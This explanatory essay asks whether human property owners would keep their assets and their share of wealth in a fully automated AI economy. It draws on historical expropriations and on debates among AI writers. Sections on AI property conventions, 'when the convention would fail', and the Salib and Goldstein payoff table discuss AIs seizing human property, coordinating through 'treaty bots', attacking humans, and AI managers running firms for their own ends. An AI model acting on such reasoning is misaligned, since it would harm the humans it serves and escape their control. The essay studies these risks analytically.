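Osage headrights have survived in law for 120 years and still pay, but a headright was worth only as much as the guardian, trustee or spouse handling the money let the owner keep. The legal claim was still useful, because the lawsuit eventually recovered some of that money. The samurai and the Indian princes had no comparable claim left to sue over.

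### How quickly the payments ended

The table counts from when each group lost its role or its political power.

| Group | Lost role or power | Lost payments | Years between | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samurai | 1873, conscription | 1876 | 3 | A government run mostly by former samurai |
| Bannermen in the provinces | 1912, abdication | mostly 1912–14 | 0 to 2 | Local military governments |
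| Bannermen in Beijing | 1912, abdication | 1924 | 12 | A warlord |
| Indian princes | 1947–49, joining India | 1971 | 22 to 24 | An elected parliament |
| Osage | 1906, federal control of minerals | Partly, by the early 1920s | about 15 | Congress, local courts and guardians |

How long the bannermen's pay lasted depends heavily on the starting date. It lasted about sixty years if counted from the Taiping Rebellion, when they lost much of their military role, instead of from the abdication.

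Four cases can't show how often guaranteed payments fail. These are well known partly because they ended dramatically or, for the Osage, led to murder. Calculating a failure rate would require a list of all such guarantees, including those that governments kept paying. The samurai, bannermen and princes were also old elites whose privileges were easy to attack, and the Osage were a small minority under another people's government. A payment that most voters receive, or expect to receive, could be much safer.

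### Pensions and the Alaska dividend

State pensions are the best counterexample. The United States has paid monthly Social Security benefits since 1940, although the Supreme Court ruled in 1960 that workers have no contractual right to them. American retirees therefore had a weaker legal guarantee than the Indian princes, but their payments have lasted about four times as long.

American retirees vote in large numbers. About three-quarters of citizens aged 65 and over voted in 2024, compared with fewer than half of those aged 18 to 24. Workers also have a stake in Social Security, because most expect to collect it one day and many would otherwise have to support their parents. When the program ran short of money in 1983, Congress delayed one cost-of-living increase and began taxing some benefits. It made its largest cut by raising the full retirement age from 65 to 67, but so gradually that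 the change affected nobody who had already retired.

Alaska's dividend is closer to an income from ownership, because recipients don't have to work for it first. The state puts part of its oil revenue into an investment fund and has paid nearly every resident a yearly dividend since 1982. In 1999 state leaders asked voters whether the government could spend some of the fund's earnings, and 83 percent said no.

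But when oil prices collapsed, the governor cut the 2016 dividend roughly in half, and the state's Supreme Court ruled that he could. The constitution protects the fund's principal but not the dividend, so legislators now decide each year how much to pay. The dividend was $1,000 in 1982 and $1,000 again in 2025, when that sum bought about 30 percent as much. Alaskans' votes have kept the dividend in place for more than forty years but have not protected its value. The state has no general income tax, so legislators who want a larger dividend usually have to cut public services, draw more from the fund or introduce a tax, all of which the same voters dislike.

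## Would human owners' property be respected in an economy run by AI?

Retirees and Alaskans can vote, and their governments still need people who work and pay taxes. Writers on AI disagree about whether anything would protect human owners once machines did all the work. Some expect officials who control obedient AI systems to seize human property, while others worry that AI systems would take it themselves.

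### How a state could take shares without losing output

In his 2026 essay *No-One Escapes the Permanent Underclass*, Fernando Borretti argues that the state would seize human owners' property. In his scenario, AI does all the work and a thin layer of humans owns the companies. These owners produce nothing, and the state doesn't need them as officers or administrators, the way it once needed aristocrats. Their wealth consists of legal titles that only the state can enforce. In a major war, the government wants their factories and the owners go to court, so the government arrests them and transfers their shares. The AI running Raytheon, an American missile maker, keeps making missiles under a board that now includes generals and members of Congress.

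Borretti argues that the usual reason for a country to respect property, that doing so makes it richer, holds only because humans work and invest less when they expect to lose the proceeds. Obedient AI systems would work just as hard for a new owner. In an economy run by them, Olson's stationary bandit, a ruler who limits what he takes so that his subjects keep producing, would lose no output by taking everything.

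This explains why seizure would be easy, but not how often governments would want it. Democracies at war have not usually expropriated their rich citizens. When the United States took over its railroads in December 1917, it paid the companies their average earnings of the previous three years, and it returned the lines in 1920. But the government also needed investors to buy war bonds and experienced managers to run the trains.

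Owners with less leverage did worse. In 1942 the American government forced about 120,000 people of Japanese descent to leave the West Coast, and many had to sell their farms and shops for very little. The immigrant generation could not become citizens or vote. The government eventually paid about $37 million on claims of $148 million under a 1948 law.

Owners could also lose their protection without a war, as AI replaced citizens as the source of the taxes, labor and soldiers that governments need. In *Dos Capital*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz endorses an argument by the researcher Jan Kulveit that humans' shares of capital and of useful military force would both fall toward zero. Under this argument, threats by humans would then stop working, and humans would lose control over the state.

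### Roman senators and their soldiers

Today's rich may also resemble the senators of the late Roman Empire, who drew enormous rents from their estates but relied on professional soldiers, many of them recruited outside the empire. The leaders of these soldiers eventually ruled the western provinces. On this view, rich people are funding the AI systems that will replace them.

The outline is right, but the senators' losses were slower and more uneven than it suggests. The Vandals captured Carthage in 439 and confiscated many of the best estates around it. In Italy, many senators kept estates and high offices under the general who deposed the emperor in 476 and under the Gothic kings who followed him. Historians still argue about what these new rulers took to pay their troops. Walter Goffart proposed in 1980 that the soldiers mostly received a share of the taxes instead of land. The war that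 ruined many Italian senators began only in 535, when the eastern empire tried to reconquer Italy.

The historian Chris Wickham has argued that the richest families lost much of their wealth because the Roman Empire broke up. They owned land in several provinces and could not keep it across the new borders. Many families that stayed prominent took up new careers as soldiers or churchmen. Gregory, who came from a senatorial family in Gaul and became bishop of Tours in 573, claimed that all but five of the earlier bishops there were his relatives.

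The Italian senators kept much of their property for about two generations after the last western emperor fell, but they also helped the new kings govern. Their case is therefore weak evidence about what would happen to passive owners who have nothing to offer a new ruler.

An earlier Roman case fits passive owners better. In 82 BC the general Sulla began publishing lists of enemies whom anyone could kill and whose property the state would take. Plutarch writes that Quintus Aurelius, who had stayed out of politics, found his name on a list and said that his estate was prosecuting him. Somebody killed him soon afterward.

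### Property as a convention among AI systems

Guive Assadi argues in *The case for AI property rights* that human property would be much safer if AIs could own things too. Under his proposal, AIs with lasting goals could earn wages, sign contracts and hold land or shares. Humans would no longer own the AIs, but they could own nearly everything else, including data centers and the companies that make AIs.

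Assadi treats secure property as a convention that people follow because they expect others to follow it. For example, Alaska's wealth, excluding federal property, is about $1 trillion, and the other 49 states have enough votes to change the Constitution and take it. Assadi argues that they don't mainly because everyone else would fear losing their own property next, and would work and invest less. By the same reasoning, AIs that owned property would fear being next if humans were robbed, even if no human did any useful work.

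In the podcast interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, Daniel Filan asked why AIs wouldn't rob only those who do nothing useful. Assadi replied that newer models may eventually make every AI obsolete. An old AI living on its savings would be like a human shareholder, so it would have reason to oppose a rule that lets others rob the idle. Even AIs that never expected to become obsolete might hold back from robbing weaker ones, because the weaker ones could refuse to work or destroy their own data centers. Filan pointed out that AIs, unlike human conquerors, could run more copies of themselves on the computers they seized, which would make robbing weaker AIs more tempting.

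A simple model shows how much fear this argument needs. Suppose AIs own property worth A, humans own property worth H, and both earn the same return, which their owners spend. The AIs discount the future at a rate r and already face a yearly chance h of losing everything. If robbing humans raises that chance by d, robbery pays when

H / A > d / (r + h)

The table assumes a discount rate of 5 percent and an existing risk of 0.5 percent a year.

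| Human property relative to AI property | Rise in yearly risk needed to deter robbery |
|---|---|
| 10 times as large | 55 percentage points |
| Equal | 5.5 |
| One-tenth | 0.55 |
| One-hundredth | 0.055 |

Fear of setting a precedent would therefore protect humans poorly while they owned most of the economy, but much better once they owned very little. Dilution, discussed in the next section, would shrink humans' share of the economy but also reduce the gain from seizing it. The model leaves out the losses from a fight, and including them would help humans a little.

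It also treats the AIs as a single decision-maker. If they decide separately, an AI that steals keeps everything it takes, while all the AIs share the extra risk. Filan imagined each AI having a 0.5 percent chance of expropriating someone. With 100 independent AIs, there would be a 39 percent chance that at least one did, and the others would then have less reason to hold back. Assadi found this somewhat concerning but thought AIs might police one another.

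### When the convention would fail

The convention would not restrain a single AI that could do without the rest of the economy. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, compares human property claims against such a system to waving a crayon-written card at the sea. Such an AI could emerge if AI research sped itself up, with each doubling of total research effort more than doubling the efficiency of software. Assadi thinks there is about an even chance that software has recently improved this fast, but only a 5 to 10 percent chance of a runaway explosion, because supplies of chips and new data could not grow as quickly. Assadi calls the underlying estimates extremely noisy.

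AIs might also coordinate well enough to rob humans and still trust one another. They could build what Assadi calls a treaty bot, an AI that the parties to an agreement design together to enforce it. Assadi expects hidden flaws and private information to limit such schemes. But the argument that AIs would respect human property assumes they can coordinate well enough to punish thieves but not well enough to agree on how to divide up that property, and human governments have often both punished thieves and divided up people's property by agreement.

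Finally, AIs might see themselves as one side and humans as the other. Assadi thinks this is more likely if AIs have no rights, and points to slave revolts that ended in massacres of free people, as in Haiti in 1804. *Against Coercion* (2026) argues that AIs with a secure legal right to their own computing resources would find a violent takeover inefficient and would want the law to protect them from each other. But *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) warns that some rights could make a takeover easier by giving AIs more legitimate power.

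Assadi told Filan that the risk of a catastrophe such as human extinction or slavery would still be roughly 5 to 10 percent if AIs had property rights, and perhaps twice as high if they didn't. These are guesses, and they don't include milder losses such as the seizure of some human property. Property rights for AI would do little to stop a human government from seizing shares, unless the AIs were willing and able to resist.

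### War Communism and conquest

Assadi cites Soviet Russia as evidence that seizing property ruins an economy. Under War Communism, between 1918 and 1921, the Bolsheviks nationalized industry, took grain from peasants and banned private trade. According to the figures Assadi gave Filan, industrial output fell by 80 percent, the grain harvest by 40 percent and the populations of Moscow and Petrograd by almost 60 percent. But Russia was also fighting a civil war and had lost access to much of its coal, oil and foreign trade, so expropriation can't account for the whole collapse.

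The recovery is more informative because the economy needed secure rewards for people who worked, but recovered without restoring passive owners' property. In 1921 Lenin legalized private trade and let peasants sell whatever grain they had left after paying a fixed tax. Industrial output was back near its 1913 level by about 1927, although former landlords, shareholders and bondholders had recovered almost nothing. Japan also took its landlords' fields, paying almost nothing for them, and then grew very rapidly for two decades while private business was largely secure.

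Assadi argues that conquerors rarely took everything. The Aztec royal family joined the Spanish nobility, and some Indian princes kept their lands throughout British rule. The Mongols considered turning northern China into pasture until an adviser, Yelü Chucai, persuaded them to tax the Chinese instead. These examples are broadly right, but the conquerors spared people who were useful to them. Chinese farmers grew the grain that the Mongols taxed, and Assadi told Filan that keeping the Aztec royals made Mexico easier to run.

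Assadi accepts that the British takeover of Tasmania was close to total expropriation, and attributes this to an enormous gap in technology and the lack of any Tasmanian authority that could negotiate. The historian Henry Reynolds disputes the second point. He argues that the Aboriginal survivors who moved to Flinders Island in the 1830s had made an agreement with the colonial government, which failed to keep it. This would make Tasmania another example of a promise that the weaker side could not enforce.

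### Property that was secure only for some

Mowshowitz thinks AIs might take human property while continuing to respect each other's, and says groups with wealth but no power have often been treated this way. Much of the history supports this. For example, the people who bought the English monasteries' land from the Crown paid about the normal price, so they evidently didn't expect their own property to be taken.

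English law also gave husbands and wives different property rights for centuries. A husband took over his wife's money and goods when they married and controlled the income from her land, until Parliament changed the rules in 1870 and 1882. This did not make men's property less secure, because men knew the rules would never be applied to them. Similarly, a rule that weakened only humans' property rights might leave AIs' property just as secure.

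The history of the Cherokee is even harder to reconcile with Assadi's view that humans would be safer if they and AIs were already part of the same property system. By the 1820s many Cherokee were farming in the American way, and in 1827 they adopted a written constitution. In 1832 they won a Supreme Court ruling that Georgia's laws had no force in their territory. Georgia gave their land to white settlers by lottery anyway, and the army forced most of the remaining Cherokee out in 1838.

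Assadi calls this irrational because other tribes stopped trusting American promises and the government had to fight more expensive wars. But Assadi's argument requires white Americans to have concluded that their own farms were at risk, and they did not.

British peers lost their dominance, but no government expropriated them. They are a better precedent for Assadi's side than Alaska is. The laws that protected a duke's land also protected farms, shops and factories, so millions of other people had a reason to defend those laws. But the peers could still vote or sit in Parliament, and the other owners could easily imagine themselves in the peers' position.

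Human owners might gain similar protection by holding the same kinds of assets as AIs, under the same law. This would not be enough if the people or AIs in charge wanted to single out human owners, as the Nazis singled out Jewish shareholders.

### Pensioners and trading partners

Dwarkesh Patel compares humans in an AI economy with American retirees. Patel estimates that someone with a six-figure income pays about 20 percent of it to old people. Few workers would give that much to strangers voluntarily, but paying is easier than emigrating or becoming an outlaw. AIs might likewise accept a moderate tax to support humans, though not one of 99 percent.

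The comparison assumes that humans still control the state that collects the tax. AIs would also lack most of workers' reasons for supporting pensions. An AI that expected to become obsolete might want a pension system, but it could prefer one that covered only AIs.

Patel adds that humans will begin with a lot of leverage, because they own the computers and factories, and early AIs will still need people to do physical work. An AI company that leased factories from humans could grow faster than one that started from nothing in the desert. But this leverage is greatest at the beginning, so humans would have to use it then to obtain promises that AIs would still keep decades later, which is the commitment problem again. A reader replied to Patel that groups that lost all their economic power but kept their political power seem "rare or nonexistent".

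Trade could make the promises easier to keep. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that AIs should be able to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, so that both AIs and humans gain more from repeated trade than from fighting. The table shows the payoffs Salib and Goldstein assume if AIs instead have only simple protections, such as a right not to be deleted.

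| | Humans exploit AIs | Humans leave AIs alone |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | AIs 1,000, humans 1,000 | AIs 5,000, humans 0 |
| AIs obey | AIs 1,500, humans 3,500 | AIs 3,000, humans 3,000 |

In Salib and Goldstein's model, without protections, humans who attacked peaceful AIs would get a payoff of 5,000 and the AIs would get 0, so each side does better by attacking. The protections move 1,500 from humans to AIs, which is enough to make exploited AIs obey because they need more than 1,000 to prefer obeying. Humans need more than 3,000 to prefer exploiting AIs to leaving them alone, so no transfer would work if the two sides had 4,000 or less to divide. Salib and Goldstein also doubt that AIs would believe in such protections, because humans could gain by withdrawing them later.

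The same reasoning counts against human rentiers. A dividend to someone who offers nothing in return is also a pure transfer, so AIs in control would gain by stopping it unless they feared the consequences. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence*, a 2025 paper, argues that a selfish AI would avoid robbing humans because they could respond by producing less. That argument doesn't protect passive owners either, because they have no production to withhold.

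Salib and Goldstein reply that humans may have something to trade for longer than many people expect, even if AIs are better at everything. Suppose an AI can produce either $1,000 of research or ten clean rooms in an hour, while a human can clean one room. If the number of AIs is fixed, an AI gives up $100 of research for each room it cleans, so it would gain by paying a human $50 to clean the room instead. But if anyone can run another copy of the AI for $2 an hour, an AI can clean a room for 20 cents. A human could then earn at most 20 cents an hour from cleaning, and few could live on that. Under full automation, AI labor is cheaper than human labor by definition, so such trade could protect humans only during the transition.

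### Courts, elections and AIs that obey the law

Governments have sometimes protected people who had little economic power. *Democracy isn't ready for the AI revolution* says that civil society, the rule of law and organized political parties help democracies survive, but that these depend on the underlying distribution of power. According to Qureshi, Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought thinks a small group with very capable AI could make elections, courts and strikes ineffective without abolishing any of them.

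AI companies might reduce this danger by building systems that obey the law. A commenter on the LessWrong forum post *on owning galaxies* thinks future AIs may follow written rules, as companies already intend, and that these rules will forbid them to break national law. Existing forms of government and money could then survive, partly because many powerful people are rich and partly because nobody would have time to replace the system. Another commenter replied that newly powerful groups often overthrow old elites during technological change, and expected the officials overseeing AI to displace the shareholders.

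An AI that obeyed the law would refuse to steal a shareholder's property, but it would also carry out a law that canceled the shares. Human owners would then depend on whoever could change the law. A constitution can make such changes harder, but India's delayed the abolition of its former princes' state payments by only about a year.

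## Would human owners keep their share of a fast-growing AI economy?

Even if courts protected every share and bond forever, human owners could still lose most of the economy to dilution. Beren argued in May 2024 that this would happen by default. By contrast, Trammell and Patel, in their December 2025 essay, expect nearly everything to end up with the people who are richest when full automation arrives, or with their heirs.

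### The comparison with landed aristocrats

Landowners began the Industrial Revolution with most of the capital and control of the state, but within one or two centuries they had lost most of their influence. Beren thinks the same could happen to humans, even if they start out owning all the capital in an AI economy.

Human owners might lose their share partly because the most valuable kind of capital changes. Factories replaced farmland, and AI systems or computing power might replace much of what people own today. Owners could try to buy a little of everything, but index funds mostly hold established companies, and much of the growth in a boom comes from new ones. The best new companies may not need outsiders' money. Many early industrialists bought one factory or mine with a small loan and used the profits to expand.

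Some of the gains also go to whoever uses the capital. Feudal lords could take almost everything a tenant produced beyond subsistence, because everyone knew roughly what a field would yield. They could not do this to an industrialist, who knew far better than they did what a factory would earn. Similarly, if an AI agent rents $100,000 worth of computers for $50,000 a year, earns $60,000 a year with them, and can keep the difference, it can buy its own computers within ten years.

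Finally, owners find it hard to supervise managers, and AI managers would be faster and better informed than human ones. The political theorist James Burnham predicted in 1941 that managers would displace capitalists. Milanović and Gilman (2026) point out in *The End Of Upward Mobility* that managers became capitalists instead. About 3 percent of Americans are now in the top tenth for both labor income and capital income. AI managers could also become capitalists if someone paid them in shares and the law let them keep the shares. Even without shares, they might run a company for their own purposes while humans remained its legal owners.

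### How a small leak adds up

If the original owners lose a fixed fraction of their share in each round of growth, then

share after n rounds = (1 − fraction lost)^n

If human owners lose 1 percent of their share each round, they still have about 37 percent of it after 100 rounds (0.99^100). Beren doesn't say how long a round lasts, only that faster growth makes it shorter. If a round is the time the economy takes to double, 100 rounds take about 2,300 years at 3 percent annual growth but only about 260 years at 30 percent.

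Beren thinks incumbents keep far less than 99 percent of the value in each round, and probably less than half. The table shows how humans who start out owning everything would fare after the economy doubles ten times, to 1,024 times its original size.

| Share lost per doubling | Human share of the economy | Human wealth compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 926 times |
| 10% | 35% | 357 times |
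| 25% | 6% | 58 times |
| 50% | 0.1% | the same |

If newcomers take half of the new wealth in each doubling, they gain a quarter of all wealth, as in the third row. After about 26 years of 30 percent growth, humans would be 58 times richer but own only 6 percent of the economy. Beren's predictions that humans' share would collapse and that they would probably get richer can therefore both be true, unless newcomers gain close to half of all wealth in each doubling.

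The formula assumes that wealth moves only from humans to AIs, but a tax could return some of it. If humans lose 10 percent of their wealth to AIs in each round and receive 5 percent of the AIs' wealth in tax, the human share settles at one-third. Humans would need political power to collect such a tax. Beren expects their political power to outlast their economic power, but doesn't say by how long.

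### Why old fortunes might gain

Trammell and Patel argue that the rich have not already come to own everything because production needs workers. A worker with two hands gains little from a third hammer, so when the rich save more, the return on capital falls and wages rise, which limits inequality. Under full automation, robots can use the extra hammers, so the return on capital need not fall as capital accumulates.

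Differences in saving matter much more when returns are high. Suppose two families start with equal wealth, and one saves 90 percent of its return while the other saves half. At a return of 5 percent, the first family is 1.8 times as rich as the second after 30 years. At 30 percent, it is about 20 times as rich. A family that spent all its wealth could not earn it back.

An owner's share also depends on how much risk they take. Trammell and Patel expect the winners to invest roughly by the Kelly rule, which maximizes the expected logarithm of wealth. In Haghani and Dewey's coin game, players following the rule would bet 20 percent of their money each time. Investors tend to go bust if they bet much more than the Kelly amount and fall behind if they bet much less.

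New entrepreneurs currently interrupt this process. Founders and early employees receive much of the gain from fast-growing companies, so the largest new fortunes don't all go to people who were already the richest. Trammell and Patel expect this turnover to end once the entrepreneurs are AIs that people own and pass on to their heirs.

Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* summarizes an argument from the blog No Set Gauge that wealth inequality will stop changing. If everyone has equally good AI investment advice, everyone earns the same return and keeps the same relative position. But people would also have to save at the same rate for their positions to stay fixed.

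### Whether AIs can own property

Beren and the essay disagree mainly about who captures new growth. In Trammell and Patel's economy, when an AI starts a successful company, the profit goes to the AI's human owner. The aristocrats would have been in a much stronger position if they had owned the industrialists in this way. In Beren's economy, the AI can keep some of the profit.

If AIs could own property, Trammell and Patel's reasoning about patience would work against humans. Suppose AIs begin with 1 percent of all wealth and everyone earns 30 percent a year. If the AIs save all their earnings and humans spend half of theirs, the AIs own half of all wealth after about 37 years, although human wealth has also grown more than 150-fold. Zvi Mowshowitz similarly finds it odd that Trammell and Patel expect charitable trusts, but not AIs, to grow into major owners.

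Paying wages to AIs would shrink the human share faster. Assadi told Filan that humans in such an economy could be "pure rentiers", while AIs did all the work for pay. If AIs earned 60 percent of all income as wages, and both sides saved everything, humans would lose 30 percent of their share each time the economy doubled. When a reader asked whether AIs with property rights would soon own everything, Salib and Goldstein replied that this depends on whether humans keep an advantage in producing some goods, which they would not under full automation.

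Patel argues in *Give AIs a stake in the future* that human shares will remain meaningful only if AIs also have an interest in the legal system. But giving AIs property rights, which might stop them from stealing human wealth, would also let them become richer than humans. An owner who cares only about living well should probably accept that trade, but it is much worse for anyone who wants humans to stay in control.

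Beren would rather prevent AIs from becoming independent economic agents, and sees little direct commercial reason to create such agents because companies mostly want systems that follow instructions. Mowshowitz thinks it would be very difficult for AIs to operate and transact without property.

A proposal in Delaware might let AI agents transact without owning anything for themselves. *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, July 2026) outlines a company that an AI agent would run. The company could hold and sell property, but it would have a single human or corporate member, according to *Delaware AIC* (Stan, 2026). In an ordinary limited liability company, the member is the owner. Legislators will probably receive the bill in 2027, according to Spotlight Delaware.

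Other states are moving to rule out ownership by AI systems. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio?* counts twelve states with bills that deny AI consciousness or legal personhood, or contain related provisions. Four of the bills have passed. The Ohio bill would also stop AI systems from owning property or managing bank accounts, according to Fox News.

A ban on AI ownership would still allow an AI to run a charitable trust that reinvested all its income forever, and the trust's wealth would be of no use to any living human. Trammell and Patel expect trusts and foundations that spend slowly to own a growing share of the economy.

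### How well the industrial comparison fits

The history of British peers shows that owners can lose most of their relative position without expropriation, but it explains less well why this would happen to human owners in an AI economy. Owners of robots can build more robots, whereas landowners as a class could not use their rents to create more land. Many British landowners were also legally barred from selling their estates to buy shares. Swedish nobles lost most of their share of wealth before Sweden industrialized.

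Rising wages also helped newcomers catch up with old landowners, because workers and professionals could save part of their pay. Under full automation, humans could no longer build wealth this way, and AIs could do so only if they kept their earnings.

American rich lists are a closer comparison in one respect, because the families on them could buy shares in thousands of companies. They still fell behind, partly because of spending, taxes and gifts, and partly because founders of new companies, whom no investor could own, overtook them.

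Beren's comparison therefore fits an economy of independent AIs fairly well. If people own the AIs, it fits poorly, at least for humanity as a whole, though a small investor could still lose share to larger ones.

### Whether capital would take all the income

The economist Brian Albrecht disputes a different part of Trammell and Patel's argument in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026). He accepts that AI could raise capital's share of income, but thinks the share might stop rising at 60 to 80 percent. For it to reach 100 percent, machines would have to replace humans perfectly in every task, or capital would have to grow faster than labor forever.

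Investors keep adding capital only while its return covers both what savers demand and what the equipment loses in value. If savers wanted 3 percent a year and AI hardware lost 30 percent of its value each year as newer models replaced it, new machines would have to produce at least 33 percent of their cost every year, however many machines already existed. If the return fell below that, capital would stop growing relative to labor, and workers would keep some of the income.

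Machines become obsolete quickly when a dollar buys better ones than it did a year earlier, but that also encourages investment, so fast obsolescence alone doesn't answer the question. Albrecht acknowledges that either effect could be larger. Mowshowitz objects that it makes no sense to ask how easily capital can replace labor once it has already done so. That objection is fair for a world where labor has been replaced, but Albrecht is mostly interested in the decades before then.

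Albrecht's model also divides income between labor and capital but doesn't specify who owns the capital. If capital's share of income stopped rising at 70 percent, humans would still earn wages, but AIs could come to own most of the capital.

Obsolescence is a more immediate problem for passive owners. A landowner could spend all his rent and still have the land. If AI chips lost 30 percent of their value a year, an owner who spent all the income from them would have 17 percent of the original capital left after five years. Shareholders avoid this only if the company's managers replace the equipment before paying dividends.

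### Large investors and households with a house

The largest owners would have better access to the fastest-growing companies. Private companies held 8 percent of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19 percent today, according to Trammell and Patel. When they wrote, an ordinary American could not buy shares in the AI company xAI through a retirement account, but the sultan of Oman could invest in it. Small investors could get some indirect exposure to private AI companies, for example by buying shares in Microsoft, which had a stake in OpenAI.

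Trammell and Patel expect this gap to persist because more of a company's value now lies in technology that outsiders can't easily assess, but that large investors can afford to investigate privately. AI might narrow the gap by making such companies easier to value, or by making it cheaper to pool small savings.

Most households own very little stock of any kind. The richest 1 percent of American households own 54 percent of publicly traded shares and the poorest half own 1 percent, so the average household in the top 1 percent owns 2,700 times as much stock as the average household in the poorest half. The poorest half hold about 50 percent of their wealth in real estate.

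A cheap house would gain little from automation. It plays no part in making chips, robots or electricity, and the building wears out. Much of its value may come from being near people and their jobs, and that proximity would matter less. The land alone is usually worth little. The $411,000 price of a median American house would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana.

Suppose a household owns a $400,000 house and $20,000 in shares, and shares begin to return 30 percent a year. If wages stopped immediately, the shares would pay $6,000 a year, and the family might have to sell the house. If wages lasted another ten years and the family reinvested its returns, the shares would be worth about $276,000 and pay $83,000 a year. When wages stop could matter more to this household than humanity's total share of the economy.

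Governments could also give people capital. Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, compare a state investment fund that pays dividends with a scheme that gives each citizen shares directly. The fund would be useful if only large investors could buy into private companies, because it could pool everyone's money. Albrecht warns that taxing capital to pay for redistribution would reduce investment, and therefore wages, while people still depended on them.

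Trammell and Ho also consider giving citizens physical control of some equipment, including a switch to shut it down. Owners could then stop production as striking workers do, which would give them leverage that most passive rentiers have lacked. Trammell and Ho warn that such switches could be extremely dangerous in critical infrastructure.
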